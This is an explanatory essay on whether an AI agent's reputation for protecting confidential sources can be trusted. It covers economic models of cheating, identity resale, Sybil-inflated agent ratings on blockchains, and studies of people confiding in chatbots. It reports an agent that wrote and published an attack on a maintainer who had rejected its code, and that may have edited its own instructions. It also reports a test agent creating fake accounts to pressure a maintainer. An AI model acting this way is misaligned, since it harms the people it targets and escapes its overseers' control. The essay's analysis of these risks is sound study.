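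Even this severe punishment isn't enough in an ordinary competitive market, because competition pushes the price down towards cost, and a firm that earns nothing above its costs loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must pay a premium, so that an honest firm has a continuing profit to protect. The present value of that profit has to exceed what the firm could gain by cheating once. At an interest rate of 5% per period, an honest firm's profits from the current period onward are worth 21 times one period's profit, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than that.

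Sources don't normally pay the people who protect them, so any premium would have to come from others, such as a newspaper's readers or a law firm's clients. If an agent's principal earns only enough to cover its own costs, it would lose little money by losing its reputation. Klein and Leffler would predict that it cheats, but only because they assume its staff don't care about keeping promises.

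Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculates how large the premium must be. The formula in an earlier version of the article, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, is:

price = cost of good quality + r × (cost of good quality − cost of the lowest quality)

Suppose that handling a source carefully costs $1,000, handling one carelessly costs $200, and r, the interest rate per period, is 5%. If everyone notices carelessness immediately, a premium of $40 per case is enough to make care worthwhile. If buyers notice only one lapse in five, the required premium rises fivefold, to $200. Long delays before anyone notices also raise the required premium. Unreported betrayals therefore weaken the record as evidence and also reduce what a betrayer can expect to lose.

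Klein and Leffler also assume, in a footnote, that a firm caught cheating cannot return to the industry under a new name. This is a strong assumption for firms and an even stronger one for software.

### A model for AI agents

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) drops that assumption. It models an AI agent that earns money by handling other people's business and can start again after cheating them. The model's quantities are below, each with a rough equivalent for an agent that works with sources.

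| Symbol | Meaning in the model | For an agent that works with sources |
|---|---|---|
| F | Reputation score, from 0 to 1 | How well people think it treats sources |
| M | Maturity of the record, from 0 to 1 | How much recent evidence supports that opinion |
| v(F, M) | Activity that others entrust to the agent | The value of the material it is handling now |
| f | Fee per unit of activity | What honest use of the material earns |
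| θ | Share of each unit that the agent can take by cheating | What it could get by selling the material or the name |
| S | Stake per unit, a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats | The same |
| a | Yearly or other periodic cost of tying up each unit of stake | The same |
| R | Fixed cost of re-entering the market after cheating | The cost of finding new sources afterwards |

Both F and M have to be above zero for anyone to entrust the agent with anything, and a good score attracts more business when a longer record supports it. In each period, the agent either works honestly or makes a one-shot deviation, which means giving up its good reputation once for the gain that betrayal brings at that moment. Honest work earns fv, minus the cost aSv of tying up the stake and the cost of doing the job well. Betrayal earns (θ − S)v − R. If we ignore the cost of doing the job well, which only makes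 honesty less attractive, betrayal brings in more this period when:

[θ − f − S(1 − a)] × v > R

Suppose the fee is 0.05, the agent can take half of what it handles (θ = 0.5), re-entry costs 2, and there is no stake. Betrayal then earns 0.45 more per unit than honesty, so it beats one honest period once the amount handled, v, exceeds about 4.4. Adding a stake of 0.3 per unit, with a cost of capital of 0.02, reduces the advantage to 0.156 per unit and raises the threshold to about 12.8. The agent can then safely handle almost three times as much, but a successful agent may still exceed the new threshold. Removing the one-period temptation at every size would require a stake of at least 0.46 per unit, close to the 0.5 the agent could take.

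These numbers are only illustrative. In Gatta and colleagues' own baseline, v never exceeds 1, θ is 0.7, the fee is 0.06 and re-entry costs 0.05. Without a stake, betrayal pays more than one honest period once v passes about 0.08, so nearly any business an agent attracts is enough to tempt it if it looks only one period ahead.

### The value of the future

An agent that betrays people also loses future income. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, β, which is the value today of one unit of income in the next period. Suppose that betrayal ends all later income, and ignore stakes, re-entry costs and the cost of doing the job well. If v stays the same, honesty is worth fv now and in every later period, or fv/(1 − β) in total, while betrayal is worth θv once. Honesty pays only when:

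β ≥ 1 − f/θ

With a fee of 0.05 and an extractable share of 0.5, a single theft yields ten times the fee, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.9. This is Klein and Leffler's condition in different symbols. The fees earned by staying honest have to be worth at least as much as a single theft.

A minimum discount factor of 0.9 is easier to meet when periods are short. A business that handles a new source each month could value next year's income at only 28 cents on the dollar and still meet it. If suitable sources come along once a year, the business has to value next year's income at 90 cents on the dollar and be fairly sure that it will still exist. A principal that thinks there's a 15% chance each year of closing its investigations desk has a discount factor of at most 0.85, which is too low.

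The same threshold explains Gatta and colleagues' finding that a better reputation can make an agent more tempted to cheat. A better reputation is worth more to keep, because it brings in more business later, but the agent can also gain more by cheating now, because people entrust it with more. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, the first effect is stronger only if β is above 1 − f/θ. An agent with a lower β, meaning a more impatient one, becomes more tempted as its record improves. Each good case moves it closer to cheating, though it won't necessarily cheat at any particular point. In their simulations, this pattern holds when each new piece of feedback changes the reputation only slightly and starts to break down when reputations change faster.

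For the clerk, the 40 clean cases are evidence that the agent is less likely to be careless or treacherous by nature. But the agent may also have learned secrets worth selling while handling them, which would give it an incentive to betray people's trust.

The temptation to betray also depends on what happens afterward. Gatta and colleagues find that an agent is generally less tempted if it would have to start again under a new identity than if it could keep the old one with a lower score, because the old identity keeps part of its value. An agent that had protected 40 sources and exposed one could still truthfully advertise a success rate of almost 98%. But having to start again deters betrayal only if business is slow to return. If whitewashing (replacing an identity that has a bad record with a new one) cost nothing, and the new identity immediately attracted a tenth of the old business,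 honesty would never be more profitable in the example above, however patient the agent. Stealing half of that tenth every period earns as much as a 5% fee on all the old business.

Even an agent that never cheats can become careless. Gatta and colleagues show that an honest agent puts less effort into its work as its score rises, because it has less to gain from raising the score further. A longer record increases effort, because it makes a good score more valuable. Carelessness can harm a source as much as betrayal, so the clerk should consider this too.

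The model fits sources poorly in one important respect. It describes the theft of money, where the thief gains roughly what the victim loses. If the agent sold the clerk's name for a few thousand dollars, the clerk could lose a career, or be in danger as Babita Deokaran was. The agent's calculation leaves out the clerk's loss, so a stake large enough to deter a sale might be far too small to compensate the clerk for one. A hospital with millions at risk might also pay more for one name than the agent could earn honestly from the case. If the sale brought in 100 times the fee, the discount factor would need to be at least 0.99 for the agent to stay honest.

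### Selling every name at once

Gatta and colleagues' agent can steal only what it is handling at the moment. An agent that works with sources may also keep the names of everyone who has ever trusted it, and could sell them all at once. Their paper does not cover this possibility, but their model is easy to extend. Let N be the number of stored names and g the average price that each would fetch. If a betrayal still ends all later income, honesty pays only when:

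fv/(1 − β) ≥ θv + gN

Suppose that v is 10 and the discount factor is 0.95, above the 0.9 that the simpler model required. The fee and the extractable share are 0.05 and 0.5 as before, so honest work is worth 10 in total and betraying the current business is worth 5. If each stored name would sell for 0.1, an agent with 40 names could get 9 by betraying the current business and selling every name, so it stays honest. If only the length of its record changes, to 51 names, it could get 10.1 and has a reason to betray all 51 people.

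This happens because an agent can lose its reputation only once, so after deciding to betray one source, it loses no more reputation by betraying the others. The value of staying honest stops growing once the reputation score and maturity reach their maximums, but the gain from betrayal can keep growing because the number of stored names has no limit.

One objection is that names lose value over time, as sources retire, employers lose interest, and some sources identify themselves. If the agent took on ten sources a year and each name lost a quarter of its value every year, its stored names would never be worth more than 40 new ones, and in this example the agent would stay honest indefinitely. Deleting names when cases end would limit the total more reliably. Not every name would sell, probably, although some buyers, such as a government that wanted to know who talks to a particular newspaper,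 might pay extra for the whole list.

The store is a danger even if the agent never considers selling it. A thief or a dishonest employee of the principal could also consider selling it, and neither would be risking the agent's future income. The clerk might therefore do better with an agent that had protected 40 sources and forgotten them than with one that had protected 400 and kept a list.

### Whether an agent responds to incentives

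All of these models assume a party that wants future income and behaves well to get it. A newspaper or a law firm fits that description reasonably well. It's less clear that an AI agent does, because the money it earns goes to its principal, and nobody knows whether losing its reputation would matter to the agent.

Some evidence comes from public goods games, in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. When people can pay to punish players who contribute little, they contribute about 12 tokens more by the final round than without that option. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated this with AI agents based on language models of several sizes. The option of punishment lowered their final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model. Being punished in one round hardly changed how likely an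 agent was to punish others in the next, so there was little sign of retaliation.

*CoopEval* (2026) tested reputation more directly, in games where players do better together if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the others. Knowing a partner's past behaviour increased cooperation among AI agents significantly less than playing repeatedly with the same partner did, and more detailed histories slightly reduced cooperation. In 80–100% of cases, agents refused to cooperate with a partner who had just cheated. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Among players like these, an agent would have some reason to avoid a bad record but almost none to build a good one.

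Neither experiment involved anything like the clerk's situation, and the tokens were probably worth nothing to the models. An agent that had worked towards a goal for months might respond more strongly to a threat to that goal. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a penalty that deters people will also deter agents.

An agent that did respond to incentives would bring another problem. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour among AI agents, describes how cooperation often collapses towards the end of a game when the players know how many rounds there will be. In the last round, nobody has a future to protect, so cheating is safe. If everyone expects that, they have nothing to protect in the round before either, and so on backwards. An agent that knew its principal was about to replace it would be in the same position as a player in the last round. Its principal would normally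 still have a future to protect, which gives the clerk one reason to care more about the principal's incentives than the agent's.

An agent may also keep secrets because its training gave it a settled disposition to do so, even when it could gain by revealing them. That would protect the clerk better than any incentive. But the record would then be useful only as evidence of the disposition, with all the weaknesses of 40 cases handled by one system. An update to the model could also change the disposition without the record showing it.

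The principal does have something to lose, provided sources know whose record it is. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, one firm's cheating costs the whole industry sales, and the cheat bears only part of the loss. The clerk has a message from an agent whose principal they can't identify. If the agent betrayed them, the clerk would probably warn colleagues against AI agents in general, and its principal would lose very little.

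## Who owns an AI agent's reputation, and how it can be faked

The agent told the clerk that "it" had handled 40 earlier sources, but "it" could refer to at least four things. The record might belong to the model, which thousands of other agents may also use, or to the configured agent, which is the model with its instructions, memory and tools. It might also belong to the account that sent the message, or to the principal behind that account. The bearer of the reputation is whichever of these the record belongs to. The question rarely comes up with a human reporter, because the person who protected the last source is plainly the same person asking the next one. With an agent, somebody can change any one of the four without changing the other three.

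### The agent called MJ Rathbun

A software dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to find the bearer of an AI agent's reputation. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun, because the project wants a human involved in every new contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog.

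At first nobody claimed responsibility for the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" to whoever was running it. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his account of events.

The operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, they called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and said that most of their messages to it were only a few words long. They had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's character came from a file called SOUL.md, which both the agent and the operator could edit. The operator didn't know when two of its lines, including "Don't stand down", first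 appeared or changed. They denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

Outsiders can't check most of this because their only logs cover the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it.

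It would be hard for people to know which future agent to hold this episode against. Several models had worked under the name, so it would be unfair to blame any of them without knowing which one wrote the post. The instructions had changed, perhaps through the agent's own edits, and the account is now inactive. Only the operator could be held responsible for the attack, but the operator could start another agent with a clean record tomorrow. Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and law all assume that reputations are hard to build and hard to destroy, and that people can trace bad conduct to an individual. The attack on him took almost no effort to produce and could be traced only to a pseudonym.

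### Which changes a record survives

An AI agent's record is good evidence of how it will behave only while whatever produced its past conduct still determines what it does. The record deters betrayal only if whoever would commit the betrayal would also suffer the loss of reputation.

If the agent works for a newspaper and the developer replaces its model with a newer version, the newspaper still has a reputation to lose, so the deterrent remains. Some of the evidence also still applies if the newspaper's secure storage or its habit of deleting files protected the 40 sources. But the old cases no longer show how the agent would handle a clever request for a source's name, because that takes judgement and the new model may judge differently. The newspaper could test both versions on the same invented hard cases and compare the results. Until it does, it can fairly claim that the newspaper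 has protected 40 sources, but not that the current version of the agent has.

A change of instructions deserves more suspicion, because it is easier to make and harder to notice. One added sentence, such as an order to report every contact to a client, could make a safe agent dangerous, while the record would still apply after a new rule about message length. The clerk can't see which kind of change was made, so the record should carry over only if someone accountable vouches that the rules on sources are the same. If an agent can rewrite its own instructions, as Rathbun could, even the operator may not know whether those rules have changed. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that older systems for scoring members of a computer network assumed fairly stable identities and did not deal with someone replacing the code behind an identity.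 They propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity.

If the owner sells the account, none of the agent's record should carry over, even if the model and every instruction stay the same. The buyer has protected nobody and made none of the promises, but now decides what the agent does and may have received the earlier sources' files. A newspaper can reasonably keep its reputation for a while after a sale, because readers know about the sale and many of the editors stay on, whereas an account can change hands overnight without anyone noticing.

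It is harder to say how much of an agent's reputation should carry over to a copy that someone else runs. If a law firm makes an exact copy of the newspaper's agent, the 40 cases are fair evidence that the copy can resist tricks by outsiders, but poor evidence of what it will do if the law firm itself asks for a name, because the newspaper may never have asked. A betrayal should carry over more widely than good conduct. If one copy gives up a name in response to a forged request, every copy with the same model and instructions probably has the same weakness, whoever runs it. Copies also make double counting easy, since a thousand of them could each claim the same 40 sources.

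A stranger who merely uses an agent's name shouldn't inherit its reputation, but the clerk may not be able to tell the difference. Agents have already posed as human reporters, and Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots accounted for 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. A digital signature shows that a message came from whoever holds a particular secret key, so it would expose a stranger who had copied only the name, but it wouldn't reveal that the owner had sold the key or that a different model was now using it.

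For most purposes, therefore, the principal is the best bearer of the reputation. It can outlast changes of model and instructions, answer for a broken promise, and has something to lose. The agent's own record still matters, but it goes out of date sooner. This only helps the clerk if the principal is more than a name, because an operator who sets up a new company every year is no easier to hold responsible than one who opens a new account.

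### Dropping a bad name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a news report about a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and won sympathy with invented troubles. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS.

Whitewashing of this kind also hurts honest newcomers. Suppose that in one year 100 honest operators and 100 treacherous ones launch their first agents, and that five honest operators and 50 treacherous ones start again under new names after exposing a source. Treacherous operators would then have 150 of that year's 255 new names, or 59%, compared with half if nobody had started again. A source who knew nothing else would be right to trust a new name a little less than an operator known to be new.

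Friedman and Resnick show that people may have to treat newcomers badly even when almost all of them are honest. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate. If both do, each gains 1. If one betrays the other, the betrayer gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both betray, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done. In every round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players.

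When players can't change their names, they can keep up almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a player can cheat, keep the gain, and return under a new name as a newcomer. To prevent this, newcomers have to do worse than established players. Under a rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players sometimes betray newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. If a tenth of the players leave each round, their formula implies that established players must betray newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to make renaming unprofitable. This loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better.

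Sources can't exploit a new agent like this, so its dues would have to take some other form, such as a long period of low-risk cases. Those cases would reveal little about how it would handle a hard one, but they would give it more to lose by abandoning its name. For software, though, that loss may be small. One operator could run a hundred agents under different names, let each build a record on easy cases, and sacrifice one whenever a valuable secret came along. Dues discourage cheating only if an operator can't easily meet them for many agents at once.

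An entry fee high enough to deter rich players from replacing a bad name can keep poor players out. A fee that is trivial for a hospital chain might exclude a small local newsroom. Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person for each kind of activity. Its holder stays anonymous but can't return under a second one. A similar system for agents might allow each principal only one name for dealing with sources. This would make it harder for principals to escape a bad reputation, but it wouldn't stop them from selling a name that had earned a good one.

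### Buying a good name

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their past. If customers can't see when a name changes hands, names will always be traded, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2004), in *Selling Reputation When Going out of Business*, explain that this is because bad newcomers, unlike good ones, can't earn a reputation by doing good work and so have a special interest in buying one.

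Each success also makes selling the agent's account more tempting. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. So the fortieth clean case would make both the agent more convincing to the clerk and its account more valuable to a buyer.

Letting people sell names can discourage cheating by owners who are about to retire and have no future business to protect. Friedman and Resnick mention a later model by Tadelis in which the chance of a private sale removes the temptation to cheat, because the owner wants to hand over a clean name. But Marvel and Ye (2008) find in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* that when firms can sell their trademarks, they earn a smaller premium for good performance while operating and collect the full value of their reputation only when they sell. If entering the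 market is expensive, banning such sales makes society better off.

Hakenes and Peitz also show that a reputation can survive a sale that everyone can see. In their example, a doctor buys a practice in Germany. Patients learn from one treatment whether the new doctor is good, and if not, many of the most profitable patients leave. A good doctor can expect to keep them longer and will therefore pay more for the practice, so patients are right to stay after the sale.

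Sources have no such hold over a buyer. The clerk would hand over the documents once and might never learn who had revealed the clerk's identity. The highest bid for the account could come from someone who wanted to find sources. A hospital worried about leaks could buy an agent that whistleblowers trusted, then wait for its own staff to write to the agent.

### A public registry of agents

A system that lets people transfer agents' identities is already in use. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for helping agents that have never met decide whether to deal with each other. It started running on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. It works roughly as follows:

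1. **Identity.** Someone registers an agent and receives a token, a unique digital item that its owner can transfer. The token carries the agent's number and can point to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
2. **Payment.** The registry records a wallet for the agent's earnings. If the token changes hands, the registry clears this entry and the new owner has to set it again.
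3. **Reputation.** A client can post a score for the agent, with two labels of the client's choice to show what it measures. The agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but anyone else can, without proving that they ever used it. Clients can revoke a rating, but it stays visible.
4. **Validation.** Independent checkers can record whether the agent did its work correctly, for example by running the task again.

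Anyone who wants to know an agent's reputation then chooses which reviewers and labels to count, and the system returns the average.

Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so whoever buys the token also gets the ratings. After a sale, the registry clears the agent's wallet address but keeps the ratings. The transfer is public, unlike the sales in Tadelis's model, but a clerk would have to know where to look for it. Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, a proposed companion standard, would make transfers harder to detect. It would tie an agent's identity to another token, so that whoever bought that token would gain control of the agent while the ERC-8004 ownership record stayed the same. The clerk would then have to check both that record and who owns the other token.

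An agent's registered owner may not be the one running it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an account associated with the Nookplot platform had received 6,975 identities on the Base blockchain and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains where ERC-8004 was busiest, from its launch until 13 May 2026. They counted an agent as functional if it had a valid description file that listed at least one service. A listed service may not work, so the true share of working agents may be lower than the table shows.

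| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Functional agents | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

In a Sybil attack, one controller creates many false identities, for example to praise itself. The ban on rating one's own agent doesn't prevent this, because the owner can rate the agent from a new wallet. At the prices in the table, perfect scores from 40 invented clients would cost a total of about 11 cents on Base or $2.20 on Ethereum, plus the small cost of setting up their wallets. An agent may also create the false identities itself. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in a test had made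 fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybils by tracing the source of each wallet's first funds and grouping wallets with a common funder. A common funder doesn't prove a common controller, since a company might pay the fees of many genuine users. But reviewers in the largest groups also rated long series of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers had posted all 29,444 ratings.

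Even honest ratings would be hard to interpret, because some clients used the score to record an agent's revenue in dollars, and others used it for a mark out of five or a yes or no. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

An attacker can use the same weaknesses to ruin an agent's reputation. The system accepts almost any number as a score. The most heavily rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. A hospital that wanted to scare its staff away from an honest investigator's agent could do this for less than the price of a stamp. Limiting scores to 100 would stop this attack but not inflation, because one extra perfect score would still lift the median agent's average to 90.

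ERC-8004's designers never meant the raw average to measure trust. The standard warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and leaves others to work out which reviewers should count. The expected system for rating reviewers did not yet exist when Xiong and colleagues did their study.

### Making false praise expensive

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Circle, a company that issues digital dollars, try to rate services without reviews. Their system instead uses the payments that agents have already made for those services. Its basic idea is that a buyer should listen only to other buyers who have spent real money at places the first buyer already uses.

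Suppose an agent has paid $4 to a translation service. Two other buyers have spent $8 and $1 there, and the same amounts at a data service the agent has never tried. In the strictest version of Anduin, the data service's score can't exceed the agent's own $4. This limit is hard to manipulate but produces many ties. The version that did best overall multiplies the $4 by the number of buyers who have used both services, so the limit and the score are both $8.

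An attacker who owns a worthless service can invent thousands of buyers and have them all pay it. That costs only transaction fees, because the attacker gets the payments back. But Anduin ignores those buyers unless they have also paid a service that the real agent uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake service's score cannot exceed what the attacker spent in this way, however many identities the attacker creates.

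Anduin's test used records of 66 million payments worth $6.1 million in total. To put a fake service at the top of the list for all 813 buyers in the test, an attacker would have to spend $8,259, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent. With a standard method that recommends whatever similar buyers have used, the same attack would cost $358, about 23 times less. Anduin was almost as accurate as the standard method. It ranked first the service that a buyer actually chose next in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2% for the standard method.

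The protection is weaker when an attacker targets a single buyer. Deceiving the biggest buyer in the test would cost $291, about 2% of what that buyer had spent, and someone hiding a large billing fraud could easily spend more than that to deceive one clerk. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses. New buyers get no ratings until they have paid for something. As with the bearer problem, the system mixes up the records of agents that share a wallet.

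### Why sources can't leave reviews

Anduin wouldn't work for sources, mainly because it needs a public record of who has dealt with whom, which is the information a source has to hide. If the clerk's wallet paid an investigative agent the week the documents leaked, the hospital might find the payment on the ledger years later. A lesser problem is that sources don't usually pay the people who protect them.

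A wallet without a name on it may not be enough to hide a source. Xiong and colleagues exposed groups of reviewers by tracing who first funded their wallets, and a source's employer could try the same. Anduin also depends on repeat customers, because it starts from services the buyer already uses. The clerk will probably do this only once and has no earlier investigators to start from.

A cautious source would review an agent from a new identity with no history and no links to anyone. Someone inventing sources to praise the agent would do the same. A filter strict enough to remove the fake reviews would probably remove most of the genuine ones too.

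The once-only pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick suggest would help a little. An intermediary would certify each pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper so that the signature comes through on the letter inside. Forty reviews with such certificates would have to come from 40 different people, and even the intermediary couldn't tell directly who had written which. It might guess from the timing if a review appeared soon after somebody asked for a certificate, so Friedman and Resnick advise people to wait a random period before using one.

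The certificates wouldn't show that any of the 40 people had been a source or in any danger. The intermediary would also know the name of everyone who had asked for one. If it issued certificates only to people who had dealt with investigators, that list of names would be worth stealing.

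## Why people confide in machines and act on their requests

The clerk might never try to check the agent's record. People tell chatbots about their health, money and families without finding out how the chatbot treated anyone before them, and they often do what a machine asks without much thought. Disclosing something to a machine, trusting it and taking a risk because it asks are different things. People can disclose personal or sensitive information to someone whether or not they trust them. They sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they would never tell a friend, because they don't expect to see the stranger again. Trust is an attitude, and a person can trust a machine without telling it anything. Taking a risk on request is an action, and it doesn't require trust either. The employee who checked his company's system for Bastian Obermayer over the telephone had no particular reason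 to trust him.

Most chatbot users can disclose a good deal without noticing any risk, but for a source, disclosure itself is usually dangerous. If the clerk mentions the month the false invoices began, the hospital might be able to work out who talked, even if the clerk never sends a document. Research on casual disclosure is therefore relevant to the clerk, although nearly all of it concerns people with much less to lose.

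### Why machines are easy to talk to

People may confide in machines because they are less afraid of being judged. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer was running the interviewer and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things, tried less hard to make a good impression, and showed sadness more openly.

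A related explanation is that people don't expect a machine to gossip, whereas a colleague who hears the clerk's suspicions might repeat them at lunch. That expectation was reasonable when the machine was a single computer in a laboratory, but companies now store people's conversations with chatbots, and some of those conversations have leaked. In 2024, a provider called WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*).

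People also tend to confide in those who confide in them. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that people told a computer more about themselves if it first gave information about itself, even if only about things like its processing speed. They also revealed more when the questions began with trivial matters and gradually became personal. A human reporter who spends months on routine calls before asking for anything important does something similar, perhaps without thinking of it as a technique.

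If fear of judgement is the main obstacle, machines should have their biggest advantage on embarrassing subjects. *LLMs for health* (2026) reviews earlier research that fits this prediction. People generally considered chatbots the least acceptable source of medical consultation, but found them more acceptable for stigmatised conditions than for others. The more stigma people saw in a health problem, the more willing they were to tell a chatbot about it.

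It is less clear that this would help with the clerk, who is probably more worried about being fired than about being judged. A machine can remove the listener's disapproval, but not the danger from the hospital. The exception would be a clerk who had approved some of the false invoices before noticing the pattern. That clerk might be ashamed as well as frightened, and so might find it much easier to confess to software than to a reporter.

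People seem to confide in chatbots even when they doubt that their conversations will stay private. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, and 82% rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they also doubted that their conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their personal finances, and 13% legal questions. These findings may be consistent, since a person can think a medical question is sensitive and still decide that the answer is worth the risk, as patients do when they see a doctor. But they suggest that a belief that chatbots keep conversations private can't fully explain why people confide in them.

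Some people go much further and tell a machine things that could seriously harm them if other people found out. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed chat histories donated by users of companion chatbots. Among the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use, though people who donate their chats may not be typical users.

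Tran and colleagues also asked each person to judge 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. People objected less if they had given consent, if the conversations were anonymous, or if someone had removed the identifying details. Whether the recipient was a hospital, a government agency or a big technology company made no detectable difference. If sources think the same way, the name of a respected newspaper might reassure the clerk less than a clear account of what would happen to the clerk's words. But the scenarios concerned old conversations that others passed on, and people may care more about the recipient when they are choosing whom to approach.

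### What happens when an AI does the interviewing

An interview is closer to the clerk's situation than ordinary chatbot use is, because the machine asks the questions. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to text interviews about getting help with their studies, conducted by either an AI or a trained but inexpert human. All the students knew which kind of interviewer they had.

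| | AI interviewer (20 students) | Human interviewer (21 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Average text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

Each student gave the AI about 65% more text than they gave the humans, mainly because the AI took three seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39. Each answer to the AI tended to be shorter, but given the number of comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. Two people scored a sample of the answers and found no clear difference in how specific they were, though with so few students the study could have missed a moderate one.

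Only students interviewed by the AI used the button for skipping a question, and they used it 22 times. They skipped roughly one in every 30 of the AI's questions. Human interviewers asked fewer questions, but at the same rate we would expect about ten skips in their interviews. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward, that students may have treated the AI interview as a survey, or that its repeated follow-up questions may have annoyed them. Because only five students skipped questions, the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

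If refusing a machine is less awkward than refusing a person, that would be a point in favour of AI investigators, because a source who can easily refuse is more likely to mean it when they agree. Jason Leopold told Natalie Edwards that she could say no to his "big ask", but saying no to someone after months of friendly messages can be hard.

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), fifteen students talked to a voice bot over Zoom about their use of AI, and then to a human researcher about the experience. Five said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share with the bot because they did not feel watched or judged. One said the exchange felt "more anonymous". The session was no more anonymous than an ordinary interview, because a researcher was on the call, sharing a screen and taking notes, and the students had agreed to be recorded.

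Feeling unobserved also led some students to see less need to explain themselves. The bot may have been partly responsible, because only 21 of its 428 turns consisted of a request for more detail or an example, and it often asked several questions at once despite an instruction not to. It ran on a 2025 preview model, so newer systems may well do better. The students' objections to using AI where a lot was at stake might outlast these flaws. Several brought up job interviews without being asked, and took an AI interviewer as a sign that the employer didn't care enough to make an effort. The clerk might draw the same conclusion about a newspaper that used software to ask someone to risk their career.

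Surveys of people who have talked to an AI can also leave out those who refused to. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewer called 104 members of an American survey panel. Seventy picked up, but 29 of them hung up during the introduction, in which the interviewer identified itself as an AI. A human later called people who had answered at least one question, and most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer. This follow-up excluded the 29 who hung up during the introduction. Some of them may have been busy, but the rest would probably have been the least comfortable with the AI. Three of the researchers work for the company that built the interviewer.

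### Giving away more than one says

People who find a machine easy to talk to may regret what they tell it. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports on 188 people whom a chatbot interviewed about a sensitive topic. The study confirmed that people tend to overshare with chatbots, and tested whether letting them edit the transcript at the end would help. When an AI tool helped them edit, people left in less identifying information, and the interviews remained just as useful. An honest agent could offer the clerk a similar chance to edit before it passed anything on, but this would not protect the clerk from a dishonest agent, which would already have the unedited version.

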